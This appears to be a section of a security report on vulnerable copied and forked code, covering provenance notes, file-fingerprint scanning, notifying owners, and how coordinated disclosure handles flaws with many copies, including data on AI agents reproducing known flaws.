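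Provenance notes, which record where a copied file came from, take little effort to keep. *File-Level Copying* recommends collecting them automatically whenever someone copies a file, with the source's address, the exact commit and any local changes. The notes would help people who are already looking for unrepaired copies. The program by Lefeuvre and colleagues had a precision of only 41% at first. Adding a step to recognise fixes that owners had copied without naming the source raised it to 69%.

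Documenting a copy does not seem to make people check the original for fixes. Documented copies were hardly newer than undocumented ones. Code copied through a pull request had a median age of two days, compared with 175 days for other copies. However, these ages are from when the code was copied, and projects that use pull requests are probably more careful in other ways.

A scanner could work without notes by comparing each file's fingerprint with those of known vulnerable files. This would work for packages that people have vendored unchanged, which account for most of the known risk in exact copies, but it would miss the altered copies that made up most of the collection by Cao, Wu and colleagues.

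Replacing a pasted copy with a maintained package lets one release repair many projects, but developers often had a reason to copy. Among vendoring commits where developers gave a reason, about 70% were made because the upstream project was broken, slow or unresponsive, and 11% because the developers wanted the code available offline. Installing the package would not help the first group unless someone also took over its maintenance.

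Finders can also write to the owners of copies, with very different results depending on how they do it.

| Who wrote | What they sent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jallow and colleagues | Reports to 43 popular projects, many to the maintainers directly | 33 made the fix |
| Verdi and colleagues | Automated notices to 174 projects or files | 15 replies, two of them reporting a fix |
| Lefeuvre and colleagues | Notices about 127 combinations of a fork and a flaw | 13 replies, nine confirming the flaw |
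| Zhu and colleagues (fork study) | 73 pull requests | Three merged by publication |

A personal report to an active project seems to work best. The maintainers of Sony's Linux kernel for Xperia phones, for example, fixed two flaws within days of hearing from Lefeuvre and colleagues. Most of the others who replied lacked the time or people to keep up with upstream changes, so telling them was not enough. Sending more notices can also hit limits. Zhu and colleagues had to stop after 73 pull requests because GitHub's defences against abuse restricted their accounts.

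Reviewing the code after every AI-written change has better experimental support, because when asked to review their code, the agents that Sun and colleagues tested could usually identify a flaw they had just reproduced. But an agent's repair may be incomplete, so someone should test both that the attack fails and that the program still works. To find copies that were already in the project, the review also has to cover more than the latest change.

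### Announcing a flaw that has copies

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately, and they agree on a date to publish the flaw and its fix together. This works when users can install the fix that day. If other projects have copied the code, attackers also learn from the announcement about a flaw in every unrepaired copy. Security researchers call a publicly known but unpatched flaw a one-day vulnerability. A vague announcement would hardly help, because anyone can compare the code before and after the fix to find the flaw.

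AI reduces the work attackers must do after a flaw is announced. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that Claude Code, running the model GLM-5.3, reproduced known flaws in 84.5% of the tasks in CyberGym, a benchmark built from real projects. An attacker would still have to find a copy in use and get access to it. Even so, Neovim's median delay of 37 days seems long when an agent can reproduce most of these flaws by itself. Owners can use the same agents to check their copies if they hear of the flaw.

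The finder could instead tell every owner before publishing, but each additional person told may leak the secret. Suppose each owner has a 2% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10% with five owners and about 64% with 50. The finder also cannot identify the owners of many copies.

Published examples of coordination mostly involve a few known teams. A 2019 flaw that let attackers run commands affected both Vim and Neovim, and each project released its own fix. Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora have people whose formal role includes bringing upstream fixes into their packages. These arrangements depend on every project involved having a maintainer who responds.

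In 2025, a severe flaw in async-tar, a library for reading archive files, also affected its forks. The most widely used fork, tokio-tar, no longer had an active maintainer, so its users had to move to another fork, astral-tokio-tar, which had the fix. Many had continued to depend on tokio-tar because nobody had announced that its maintenance had stopped.

Someone who finds a flaw in widely copied code can start with the copies that matter most. Lefeuvre and colleagues cut their list from about 1.7 million forks to 1,364 by keeping only those with more than 100 stars and more than ten forks of their own, and their other criteria left 41 to check by hand. Stars are a rough guide, since a fork with few of them may still run inside an important system. The finder could contact the owners on the short list privately and agree on a publication date with those who reply.

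The public announcement could then include the commits that introduced and fixed the flaw, and the fingerprints of the vulnerable files, so the remaining owners could check their code. Attackers would gain little from these details, since they could get most of them from the fix.
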